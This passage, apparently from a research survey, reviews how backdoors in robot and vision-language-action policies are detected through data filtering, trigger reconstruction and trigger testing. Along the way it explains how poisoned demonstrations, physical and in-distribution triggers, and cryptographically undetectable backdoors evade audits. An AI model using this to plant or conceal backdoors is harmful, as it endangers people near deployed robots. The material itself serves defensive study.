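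The closest test of pooled robot data is in *BAFFLE* (2022), which studied backdoors in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from recorded actions and rewards. *BAFFLE* poisoned 10% of the time steps in three simulated robot-control datasets and one driving dataset, then trained policies with nine algorithms, including behaviour cloning. It ran spectral signatures and activation clustering without dividing the data into classes. The average F1 score was 0.14 for robot control and 0.34 for driving. The filters did little better than chance on the robot tasks, since flagging 12% of the inspected steps at random would score about 0.11 if a tenth of them were poisoned.

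The results for behaviour cloning varied a lot. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, clustering found 5.6% of the poisoned steps and spectral signatures found none. On the driving task, clustering found all the poisoned steps, but nearly half of the steps it flagged were clean. The driving trigger was a white patch in the image, whereas the robot triggers were ordinary velocity readings. The researchers suggest that the patch was easier to detect because it stood out from its surroundings. This fits Wenger and colleagues' explanation, but neither kind of trigger was a real object.

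At least one paper has tested activation clustering on a VLA. *ATAAT* (2026), which presents an attack, applied a simplified version to a policy on LIBERO-Spatial, the suite that varies where objects are. The attack success rate fell from 83.5% to 27.1%, a much better result than those above. The false alarm rate is unclear because the paper reports 62.5% in its text and 18.4% in its table. Even at the lower rate, a team filtering 500 clean demonstrations would lose about 92.

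### Adapting the filters to demonstrations

Grouping by action is the most tested adaptation, and it failed in both studies above. Three others look more promising: grouping by task, scoring whole demonstrations, and comparing only frames in which the robot is in a similar state. No published work appears to have tested these as backdoor filters for robot demonstrations. Kalra and colleagues, and Bühler and Schutera, poisoned behaviour-cloning data but left detection to future work.

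Grouping by task or instruction removes the variance between tasks, but it also separates the poisoned demonstrations from each other. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, the five poisoned demonstrations came from five different tasks. With about 50 demonstrations per task, each group would contain at most one poisoned demonstration, which might stand out as an outlier but couldn't form a cluster. Scores from different groups are also hard to compare. In image classification, Tamang handled this by converting each spectral score to a percentile rank within its class. But with small groups, the most unusual demonstration of every task would get the top rank whether or not it was poisoned.

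It may be better to subtract each task's average representation from its demonstrations and then pool the results across tasks. If the trigger shifts representations in roughly the same direction in every task, the five poisoned demonstrations would add up to a stronger signal. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) also pooled the whole dataset when it adapted spectral signatures to models of computer code, assuming that less than half of the data was poisoned. Later tests on code by Le and colleagues suggest that, with so little poisoned data, a robot version would need to score demonstrations along several directions rather than one.

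SPECTRE's whitening is another way to deal with task differences. In the covariance example, it would reduce the task variance from 9 to 1 and leave the trigger's variance of 1.99 as the largest. But the clean covariance is hard to estimate from so little data. With 500 demonstrations and 512 dimensions, noise alone would produce a variance of about 4. Reducing the representations to 20 dimensions would lower that to about 1.4, but this helps only if the reduction keeps the trigger's direction.

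Scoring whole demonstrations avoids treating near-identical frames as separate evidence, and it gives the auditor a complete recording to watch. Holk and colleagues compare whole episodes to find wrong instructions. Averaging suits an object that stays in view throughout, but it can hide a brief planted behaviour. If only 10 of a demonstration's 150 frames are affected, a shift of 10 in each of them becomes a shift of 0.67 in the average. Scoring each demonstration by its highest-scoring stretch would preserve the signal, but long clean demonstrations would have more chances to cause a false alarm. According to Bühler and Schutera, it is an open question how few poisoned episodes an auditor can detect and how that number changes as datasets become larger and more varied.

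The third adaptation would compare a frame only with others in which the arm is in a similar position and at a similar stage of the task. This removes much of the variation due to movement and leaves differences in the scene, including the trigger. It would also flag rare but harmless objects. *RoboDrop* (2026) describes a related method that selects VLA training data by how compatible each example's training gradients are with those expected in a similar context. The method identified corrupted demonstrations and real recording errors, but it needs a set of demonstrations known to be clean. A GoBA-style demonstration might stand out under this method because its actions conflict with those in similar scenes, but clean-label poison would be harder to catch.

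### Triggers that do form groups

Some backdoored policies represent triggered inputs differently from clean ones. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the VLA's representations of image patches containing the trigger formed a compact cluster next to the clean ones. *TMT* reports that triggered inputs shifted away from clean ones but still overlapped with them. Both results come from t-SNE plots, which project high-dimensional data into two dimensions and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The researchers also knew which inputs were triggered, so the plots don't show that a defender without that knowledge could find triggered inputs making up 1% of a dataset.

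*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) offers stronger evidence from a simple grid world in which an agent has to cross a river of lava. The trigger was an unusual arrangement of lava squares, which are an ordinary part of the scene. A detector trained only on activations from clean episodes caught up to 92% of the triggered episodes, with 3% false positives. A trigger made of familiar things can therefore produce distinctive activations, which limits how widely Wenger and colleagues' explanation applies. But the detector learned from thousands of clean episodes, and someone auditing a dataset of unknown origin may have none.

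The patch-level cluster suggests that the filters could also search the patches separately instead of averaging the whole image. A small object covers only a few patches, so averaging can weaken its signal. If the trigger affects 4 of 256 patches, a shift of 10 in those patches becomes a shift of about 0.16 in the average. A separate search would avoid this loss, but the filter would have to process 256 times as many vectors, most of them from patches that show table, wall or robot arm.

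## Can the trigger be reconstructed from the trained model?

A trigger can often be reconstructed if it is a small pattern edited into a classifier's images. When the triggers were physical objects, the best-known reconstruction method missed most of the backdoors in the main test, and no published study appears to have made reconstruction work reliably on a vision-language-action model (VLA). Reconstruction still appeals to teams that download a policy, because it needs only the trained model and some clean inputs.

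### How Neural Cleanse works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean classifier call every road sign a speed-limit sign takes large changes to the images. If the classifier has a backdoor that makes it do this when it sees a yellow note, a change the size of the note is enough. For each label, the method searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign that label to all images, then checks whether one label needs a suspiciously small change.

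A candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel, from 0 to 1. The altered image is

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$$

For each label $y_t$, the defender keeps the network $f$ fixed and uses gradient descent to find the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_{x}\ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

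over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the altered images get the label $y_t$. The second adds up the mask's values, so it penalises large changes. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up with the target label.

### An example with ten masks

Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the search returns masks of 30, 70, 80, 85, 95, 105, 110, 120, 125 and 140 pixels. The median is 100. The distances from the median, in order of size, are 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 70, and their own median is 20. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD, a measure of spread that one extreme value barely affects. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is then

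$$\frac{|30-100|}{1.4826\times20}\approx2.4$$

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so the defender would suspect a backdoor aimed at the first label. In this example, the cutoff is a mask of about 41 pixels. If the trigger had been larger and the smallest mask had covered 45 pixels, the index would have been 1.9 and Neural Cleanse would not have flagged the model.

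*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) mistakenly explains the cutoff by saying that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be backdoored. The 95% is the chance that a single normally distributed value has an index below 2. With ten labels, about one clean model in five would have at least one mask small enough to be flagged by chance. The probability that a flagged model is backdoored also depends on how common backdoors are.

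### How close the reconstructions come

The cutoff worked well on the first test models. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The method was less precise in identifying the label the attacker had chosen. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right one and 23 others.

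Every reconstructed trigger worked at least 97.5% of the time, but some looked little like the originals.

| Backdoored model | Size of original trigger (pixels) | Size of reconstructed mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 23 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574 |

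In the first four models, the attacker poisoned the data with a white square, and the search found a similar patch in the same place. In the last two, the attacker designed the trigger to activate particular neurons, and the search found much smaller patterns elsewhere in the image that activated the same neurons.

Trigger size was the clearest limit. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the method stopped detecting the backdoor once the square grew beyond 14 by 14, or 19% of the image, because the mask reconstructed for the backdoored label was then about as large as those for clean labels. The method also has to search every label, which took 5.2 hours for the network with 1,283 labels. Stopping early on unpromising labels cut this to 1.3 hours.

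### What a physical object changes

Wenger and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their face-recognition networks backdoored with physical triggers. It flagged 60% of the models triggered by dot stickers, 30% of those triggered by white tape, 10% of those triggered by sunglasses, and none of those triggered by a bandana or either of the two tattoos. There were ten models per object, so it flagged 10 of 60 overall. The rates for individual objects are imprecise, since a method that flags none of ten models could still have a true detection rate of up to about 30%.

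Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger can sit at the same pixels in every image. This assumption holds for a backdoor that responds to its object anywhere in view, because a patch in one fixed place will activate it, and for a trigger like DropVLA's red dot, which was always in the same corner. It fails when the trigger has to be in a place that depends on the scene. A bandana has to sit on a face, and faces are in different positions in different photographs. In images from a robot's wrist camera, a cup on a table changes position as the arm moves, so no single mask can represent it for a whole task.

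The method also relies on the trigger being small, but a bandana covers much of a face, and a box close to a wrist camera can fill much of the frame. Size can't explain all the failures, though, because the tattoos were small and the method still missed them every time.

Finally, Neural Cleanse pastes the trigger onto the image as a flat pattern, without shadows, perspective or anything in front of it. This probably matters less than it seems. Wenger and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with digitally inserted sunglasses and bandanas, and the real objects then activated the backdoor about as well as the inserted ones. Pasted pictures can therefore stand in for real objects, at least if someone fits them to each face, but Neural Cleanse cannot fit them.

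### Searching beyond pixels

Later methods drop the assumption that a trigger is a fixed set of pixels. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues observe that earlier searches miss triggers such as a change in an image's style, which alters every pixel differently in each image. Their method, FeatureRE, searches the network's internal features instead.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, generalise this. Their search converts the image into another representation, applies a mask and pattern there, and converts the result back:

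$$x'=\psi\big((1-m)\cdot\phi(x)+m\cdot\Delta\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the conversion and $\psi$ reverses it. If $\phi$ changes nothing, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. With other choices of $\phi$, the same search can look for triggers that are colour filters, distortions or style changes. The search is also designed to separate the internal activations that respond to the trigger from those that carry the image's ordinary content. The reconstructed triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average.

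BTI-DBF, published in 2024, first identifies the internal features the network needs to classify clean images. It then trains a generator to alter images so that those features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. This avoids having to guess the trigger's size or shape, but it assumes that the trigger's features can be separated from those of clean images. With a physical trigger the two may overlap, as Wenger and colleagues argued when filters for training data failed on their photographs.

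None of these searches is restricted to physical objects. A defender could add that restriction by searching through the inputs of a generative image model, so that every candidate looks like a plausible photograph. Alternatively, the defender could place a 3D object in a simulated scene, render the camera image, and let an optimiser vary the object's position, size and colour. Rendering would account for perspective and shadows, and a robotics team could build a real version of any object the search found. But an optimiser can move a mug across a table in small steps and can't easily turn it into a box, so the defender would have to restart the search for each type of object. No published study appears to have tried either search on a backdoored robot policy, and the number of possible objects limits how much any such search could cover.

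### The TrojAI results

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran the most extensive test of backdoor detection so far, a programme called TrojAI that began in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models got larger. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, is much faster but works poorly on large models.

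Trigger reconstruction gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds and reached an AUC of 0.96 in one object detection round. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect detector.

An AUC of 0.96 is good, but a detector with that score can still make many mistakes. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of clean models detects about 80% of backdoored ones. A stricter cutoff that wrongly flags 1% detects only about 56%. If one in 100 models in a public repository has a backdoor, only about one in seven models flagged at the 5% cutoff would be backdoored.

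Reese and colleagues list several other limits. Reconstruction takes a lot of computation. A detector built for one kind of model often fails on another, and the teams needed significant work to adapt theirs to each new domain. Models also develop backdoor-like weaknesses on their own, which they call natural trojans. They consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and triggers can be abstract. VLAs are built on such models, although a physical trigger at least has to appear in the camera image.

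### Looking for a fall in reward

A robot policy has no list of target labels, so the defender needs another sign that a candidate trigger has worked. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, an obvious sign is a drop in that reward when a backdoor makes the agent fail.

In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) searched for backdoor triggers in simulated wrestlers and runners that compete in pairs. The trigger was a sequence of movements by the opponent, which made the backdoored agent fall over or lose. To find it, the researchers trained a new opponent whose reward was the negative of the target agent's. This opponent acted for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game. Because a backdoored agent doesn't fail immediately, the opponent then stood still for 50 more steps while the researchers recorded how the target did.

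Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game. Across 500 random starting conditions, the search found a trigger for every backdoored agent and none for the clean ones. Individual searches often failed, and for the ant-like agents as few as 11.6% succeeded. At that rate, a defender would need about 25 independent searches for a 95% chance of finding the trigger. The researchers also report that three starting conditions were enough to catch every backdoor, which is hard to reconcile with the 11.6% success rate. A full search of 2,500 training rounds took about six hours on one graphics card.

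The movements it found did not always match the attacker's, but they had a similar effect. The search was also smaller than it would be for a robot with a camera, because ten steps of 17 joint commands are only 170 numbers, whereas a single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, found a cleverer signal. To plant a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent, attackers usually give it a high false reward for the planted action when the trigger is present. Many agents include a value network, which estimates future reward, and this network learns the false reward too. BIRD searches for a change $\Delta$ to the agent's observation $s$ that makes the value network most optimistic:

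$$\max_{\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[Q\big(s+\Delta,\;\pi(s+\Delta)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $Q$ is the estimated future reward. Penalties keep the change small and compact. The defender then runs the agent with the change in place and measures the real reward. For a clean agent, it should stay about the same or rise. For a backdoored one it collapses, because the agent expects a reward that the environment never pays. BIRD flags the policy if the average reward drops by at least 90% of the largest possible difference. This test doesn't depend on the trigger's size, which is an advantage over Neural Cleanse, and the researchers report nearly perfect detection.

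These methods did less well in tests by other teams. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) compared several defences on reinforcement-learning agents and found that Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did poorly because their reconstructions were inaccurate. BIRD did less well than a similar method called SHINE, which reconstructed triggers more accurately. SHINE was less effective when the trigger was a complex sequence of events.

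BIRD can't run on most policies in this field because they are trained by behaviour cloning, which produces no value network for the search to maximise. PolicyCleanse and *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) need only an outside measure of how well the agent is doing, which a simulator can supply. *Plan2Cleanse* uses a tree search that treats each opponent's move as a branch, explores the branches that hurt the target most, and replays the worst sequences to check that they reliably cause failure. It detected more than 99% of the triggers in a humanoid game without access to the target's weights.

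*Plan2Cleanse* also notes that a "move" can be the decision to show a patch in a certain place. For a robot arm, a move could be placing a certain object at a certain spot on a simulated table, with LIBERO's automatic success check as the reward. The planted task in GoBA nearly always made the original task fail, so triggering it would lower the reward. But a tall box in front of the basket would also make a clean policy fail, so the defender would have to run the same scenes on a trusted policy and look for objects that make only the suspect policy fail. Success at the end of a task is also a coarse signal, since an object that makes the arm hesitate before it carries on wouldn't change the reward.

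### Looking for a change in action

Another option is to compare actions directly, without waiting for the task to fail. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TabVLA*, the first version of the DropVLA paper, proposed a reconstruction of this kind for VLAs. It gives the same altered image to the suspect policy and to a clean reference policy and searches for the change that maximises the difference between their actions:

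$$D=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(a^{\text{suspect}}_j-a^{\text{clean}}_j\big)^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in an action, which is seven for OpenVLA. Penalties discourage changes that are too large, too strong or too scattered.

Gradient descent requires the action to change smoothly with the image, but OpenVLA picks the most probable of 256 bins for each action value. A tiny change to the image therefore usually leaves the action exactly the same, which gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. Xu and colleagues replaced the hard choice with an average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities, but their preliminary trials still "did not yield stable, high-fidelity inversions". They leave open whether the cause was their implementation or the approach itself.

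The approach may not work well, because the difference $D$ is largest when the output changes a lot in a single step. If the gripper command flips from closed (+1) to open (−1), the squared difference is 4 and $D$ is about 0.57. If the arm starts to drift toward the wrong object, with two of the seven values differing by 0.1, $D$ is only about 0.003. A behaviour like GoBA's may consist mostly of such small changes, each harmless on its own. Adding up the differences over a rollout would help, but each step changes what the camera sees next, so the optimiser would need either a simulator that can pass gradients through that change or a search method that works without gradients.

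The clean reference policy is another weak point. Two clean policies can take different routes to the same soup can, so their actions will differ on many images that contain no trigger. A defender would have to run the same search on several pairs of clean policies to learn how much difference is normal. A team that downloaded the suspect policy may have to download the reference too, and the reference might have a backdoor as well.

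### Two reconstruction methods on real robots

Li and colleagues tested UNICORN and BTI-DBF on two backdoored VLAs, as baselines for their own method of removing triggers from images while a robot runs. The trigger was a checkerboard picture covering 10% of the camera's view, and 30% of the training data was poisoned. The table shows how often the robot still performed the planted unsafe action, based on 30 trials per figure.

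| Policy and task | No defence | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, grasping a Fanta can | 96.7% | 93.3% | 66.7% |
| OpenVLA, lifting a cube | 93.3% | 76.7% | 60.0% |
| OpenVLA, extracting a tissue | 93.3% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| OpenVLA, shaking hands | 90.0% | 83.3% | 63.3% |
| DexGraspVLA, grasping a Fanta can | 96.7% | 83.3% | 56.7% |
| DexGraspVLA, lifting a cube | 90.0% | 66.7% | 56.7% |
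| DexGraspVLA, extracting a tissue | 93.3% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| DexGraspVLA, shaking hands | 93.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% |

On the first task, UNICORN prevented one attack in 30, which could easily be chance. Averaged over all eight rows, it lowered attack success from 93% to 71%, and BTI-DBF lowered it to 58%. Both also lowered the robots' average success rate on ordinary tasks, from 85% to 75% with UNICORN and 77% with BTI-DBF. When either method prevented the planted action, the robot rarely performed the intended one instead. With the trigger in view, DexGraspVLA completed its original task in 8% of trials with UNICORN and 18% with BTI-DBF.

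These results are poor for a trigger that should have been fairly easy to reconstruct. A checkerboard is flat and conspicuous, and unlike a mug it looks much the same from most angles. However, the study measured how well the methods disarmed a backdoor, not how well they detected one, and a reconstruction too rough to repair a policy might still be good enough to raise suspicion. The study doesn't explain how the researchers adapted the two methods from image labels to arm movements, and the adaptation could account for much of the poor results.

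### What a reconstructed trigger proves

If a reconstructed trigger reliably changes a policy's behaviour in scenes that the search didn't use, the policy has a weakness that someone could exploit. That is reason enough not to deploy it near people, wherever the weakness came from.

A reconstructed trigger doesn't show that anyone planted the weakness. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a case in which Neural Cleanse produced a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed trigger for the class "airplane" looked like an aeroplane. The search had found what the class looks like, and the classifier was right to treat that shape as evidence. Similarly, a pattern resembling a soup can may draw the arm of any robot that has learned to pick up soup cans. Distinguishing these cases from planted backdoors requires evidence beyond the reconstruction.

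The reconstruction also doesn't reliably show what the attacker's object looks like. In the Trojan Square model, the real trigger was 11 times larger than the pattern Neural Cleanse found and in a different place, so staff watching for that pattern would have missed it. For a physical backdoor, the reconstruction may not resemble any object. An auditor who sees a bluish smudge and suspects a blue cup should test the robot with several blue objects.

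Finding one trigger also reveals little about any others. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same label, and a single search found only one. Three rounds of searching and repairing brought all nine below a 5% success rate. A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence about a model's triggers, because the optimiser can get stuck on a poor solution. *Pick your Poison* reports this problem even for the simple patches that Neural Cleanse was designed to find.

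An inexact reconstruction can still help to repair a model. *Neural Cleanse* added reconstructed triggers to correctly labelled images and trained each of the six classifiers on them for one pass. The original triggers then worked at most 6.7% of the time. Another repair, which switched off the neurons that responded to the reconstruction, was less reliable. In the Trojan Square model, it cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original still worked 87.3% of the time. *BIRD* found the same problem when simply retraining agents on reconstructed triggers. A defender who tests a repair with only the reconstruction could therefore conclude that the backdoor is gone while the attacker's object still activates it.

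## Why can an auditor not test every possible trigger?

An auditor can't test every possible physical trigger because nobody has a complete list of objects, and each object can appear in endlessly many positions, sizes, colours and lighting conditions. Testing can still find a backdoor that activates in a wide range of scenes. An afternoon of tests could expose a policy that responds to a certain cup anywhere on the table, but the same search could take months if the cup has to be in one particular spot. Cryptographers have also proved that no feasible search can find certain backdoors, but their proof assumes that the attacker controls the training rather than only contributing recordings.

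### Where listing the candidates works

An auditor can look for a backdoor by listing the possible triggers, showing each one to the model and checking whether its behaviour changes. This works well for single words because language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary.

*TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) scans a whole vocabulary to find triggers in LoRAs, the small files of weight changes that people share to adapt image generators. The method puts every token into four short prompts, such as "a photo of [token]", and measures how strongly the LoRA's weight changes respond. A scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds. For 99.4% of the 840 backdoored LoRAs tested, the top five tokens included at least part of the real trigger. The method also wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless LoRAs.

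*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) does something similar for small language models without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of trusted models and ranks about 50,000 tokens by how unusual the changes affecting them are. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase.

Some of those phrases were four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about $5.8\times10^{18}$ four-token phrases. Khilar's method doesn't have to list them, because individual pieces of the phrase leave their own traces in the weights. Searching for whole phrases is much harder. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest to find triggers of 5 to 15 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,001, which allows about $3\times10^{22}$ sequences of just five tokens. One entry compared five models fine-tuned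 from the same base and kept only the tokens whose internal representations had changed unusually. For four of the models, this left 33 to 62 candidate tokens, or 39 million to 916 million five-token sequences, few enough for a random search to work.

### Counting scenes

There is no fixed list of objects that could be triggers. Even if an auditor's list includes mugs, mugs come in many sizes and colours. A mug's position, orientation and distance from the camera also vary continuously, as does the lighting, so there are always untested values between the ones the auditor tests.

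Suppose, purely for illustration, that an auditor tests 500 objects at 400 positions on a table, in 8 orientations and at 5 lighting levels. That makes

$$500\times400\times8\times5=8{,}000{,}000$$

scenes. At 30 seconds per rollout, the tests would take 240 million seconds, or 7.6 years.

A well-equipped team running 1,000 simulators at once could finish these tests in under three days, but the tests cover only one added object at a time. This example has 1.6 million ways to place one object and about 1.3 trillion ways to place two. Testing every pair of placements at all five lighting levels would take the same 1,000 simulators about 6,000 years.

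The grid is also coarse. On a table one metre square, 400 positions are 5 centimetres apart. To see what a finer grid costs, describe each scene by $d$ numbers and scale each one to run from 0 to 1. The possible scenes then fill a $d$-dimensional unit cube, and covering it at spacing $s$ takes about

$$\left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{d}$$

tests. A single object might need ten numbers: two for its position on the table, one for orientation, one for size, three for colour, and three for the direction and brightness of the light. With a spacing of 0.1, that is 10 billion tests, or about 9,500 years of rollouts on one robot. Halving the spacing would multiply the work by 1,024.

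### Random tests and the activation region

The auditor doesn't need a fine grid if the backdoor activates in many scenes. The set of scenes in which it activates is its activation region. If a randomly chosen test scene falls in this region with probability $p$, then $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the auditor needs $n\ge\ln(0.05)/\ln(1-p)$, which is roughly $3/p$.

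| Probability that a test scene activates the backdoor | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Time at 30 seconds per test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 15 minutes |
| 0.01 | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10 days |
| 0.000001 | 3.0 million | 2.8 years |

The number of dimensions has a large effect on $p$. If the activation region spans a share $w$ of the range in each of $d$ dimensions, then $p=w^d$. With ten dimensions, a backdoor that activates across half of each range has a $p$ of about one in 1,000, and a day of tests would probably find it. A backdoor that activates across only a tenth of each range has a $p$ of one in 10 billion.

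If a backdoor never activates in 30,000 randomly drawn test scenes, the auditor can be 95% confident that it activates in fewer than one in 10,000 such scenes. But if the trigger object isn't on the auditor's list of objects to test, no number of tests will find the backdoor. A low activation rate in random scenes also doesn't make an attack unlikely, because an attacker will put the object in the right place on purpose.

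The calculation also assumes that the backdoor activates every time the trigger is present and that the auditor notices. In the DropVLA test on a real arm, the gripper opened in only 20% of trials with the trigger object present. At that rate, the auditor would need five times as many tests. Activations are hard to notice because policies also fail without a trigger. If $p$ is 0.0001, 30,000 tests will include about three activations, but a policy that normally fails 5% of the time will also produce about 1,500 ordinary failures. An arm that takes the wrong box would stand out among them, but one that drops a screw probably wouldn't.

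### How much variation a trigger must tolerate

These numbers may well be too pessimistic. An attacker can't control the lighting, the camera or the clutter on the table, so a useful trigger has to tolerate variation, which widens its activation region. If one object activates the backdoor from anywhere, running one rollout with each of the 500 objects will find it and takes about four hours. If the object works in only a quarter of placements, testing each object in 11 random placements gives a 95% chance of finding it and takes 46 hours.

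A trigger does need some tolerance to placement, but the attacker needs much less of it than the auditor would like. Someone who can put a cup within 2 centimetres of a chosen spot needs a trigger that works in a patch about 4 centimetres wide. The auditor doesn't know which patch, and a one-metre-square table has 625 of them. Testing 500 objects in every patch would take 312,500 rollouts, or about 108 days. Several experiments indicate how much tolerance real backdoors have.

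Triggers have had mixed success in new positions. In *DropVLA*, a red dot that the training images always showed in one corner almost never worked in the centre. When Xu and colleagues trained a model with both the dot and a word in the instruction, the dot in the centre worked 31% of the time. *BEAT*'s triggers, by contrast, also worked in new placements. These results suggest that whether a trigger works in a new position depends partly on how much its position varied during training. An attacker has a reason to vary it, because a moving camera shifts the trigger's place in the image.

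The task seems to matter less, so an auditor may not have to repeat every test for every task. Xu and colleagues trained a backdoored model on the LIBERO suite that varies where objects are, then tested it on the suite that varies what the robot must do with them. The red dot still made the gripper open in 96% of the 134 trials in which the arm got far enough for the test to count.

The backdoors that Zhou and colleagues planted rarely activated when a packet of cookies had a different size or wrapper from the one in training. An auditor's list of possible triggers therefore needs to specify the size and colour of each object. Testing each of the 500 objects in four sizes and ten colours would take 20,000 rollouts, or about a week, even if position made no difference.

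Some backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. Many headbands and hats activated Wenger and colleagues' bandana backdoor. Liu and Zhang examined tokens similar to the trigger in meaning or spelling and found that most of them also activated the backdoor. But attackers can also deliberately narrow the conditions that activate a backdoor. For the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues report triggers that work only in a certain part of the image, in one colour, or on one class of object.

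A backdoor planted with a few contributed demonstrations probably generalizes only partly. The policy may respond to the trigger object across the positions and lighting in the recordings but respond poorly to a different version of the object. The test is worth running because it takes only four hours, but a policy that passes may still have a backdoor that responds to a packet of another size, or to the same packet on the other side of the table.

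### Triggers made of ordinary things

An auditor could list every object in the room and still miss a trigger that consists of an unusual arrangement of them. Vyas and colleagues call these in-distribution triggers. Each object fits the kind of scene the system expects, but the combination hardly ever occurs unless someone arranges it.

In one example, Vyas and colleagues used a single missing tile as the trigger in the video game Breakout, in which the player knocks out rows of tiles with a ball. The missing tile looked like part of the game, although the rules made that particular gap practically impossible. They tested the trigger against an existing defence that learns the normal range of variation from clean images and removes anything outside it. The defence erased a conspicuous white square, which an earlier study had used as a trigger, but not the missing tile. Computing the defence's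 filter also took several days, longer than training the agent.

More ordinary testing doesn't help much against such triggers. Vyas and colleagues ran a clean agent and a backdoored one through 1,000 trigger-free episodes of their lava-crossing game, and both succeeded about 95% of the time. On a robot, such a trigger might be a spoon lying across a bowl, where neither object alone has any effect. Li and colleagues note in their survey that triggers can also be combinations of other conditions or states of the robot itself. This further increases the number of possible triggers.

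### Why gradients help, and where they stop helping

Methods such as Neural Cleanse use gradients to find a trigger without listing candidates. A small colour image contains about 150,000 numbers, and trying every combination of just two values for each would take $2^{150{,}000}$ images. But a single gradient calculation gives the effect that a small change in each number would have on the output, and an optimiser can then adjust all the numbers at once.

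The search only works if the output starts to change before the candidate reaches the trigger. Suppose that a scene at distance $r$ from the trigger changes the policy's action by

$$e^{-r^2/2w^2}$$

where $w$ is now the width of the activation region. The change is 0.61 at a distance of $w$, 0.011 at $3w$ and about 0.000000015 at $6w$. The last of these is far too small to stand out from the policy's ordinary responses to the scene, so an optimiser that starts there has nothing useful to follow.

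The auditor therefore still needs many starting points to cover the space of possible triggers, but fewer than the number of individual tests. If gradients are useful out to $3w$ instead of $w$, the number of starting points falls by a factor of $3^d$. With ten dimensions, 10 billion tests become about 170,000 searches, each with many steps. Real networks don't follow such a tidy curve, and they may respond to partial versions of a trigger from much further away.

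Gradients are also less useful for discrete choices, such as which object or word to try. Khilar cites a trojan-detection contest in which gradient-based methods recovered only about 16% of the triggers in one language model, comparable to guessing random sentences. *Competition Report* describes one entry in which gradients did help to shorten the list. It used them to pick the 1,024 most promising tokens and then searched among those at random.

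### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a company training a classifier for a customer can plant a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so unlimited computing time could in principle still expose the backdoor.

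They prove two main results, which make different assumptions. One applies to any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. The company adds a component to the classifier that checks for a digital signature. An input with a valid signature activates the backdoor, and producing that signature requires the secret key. An auditor who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs can't detect the backdoor. Even an auditor who has the weights can't efficiently find an input that activates it, whether by gradient search or another method. That auditor might still notice the signature checker, which this construction doesn't try to hide.

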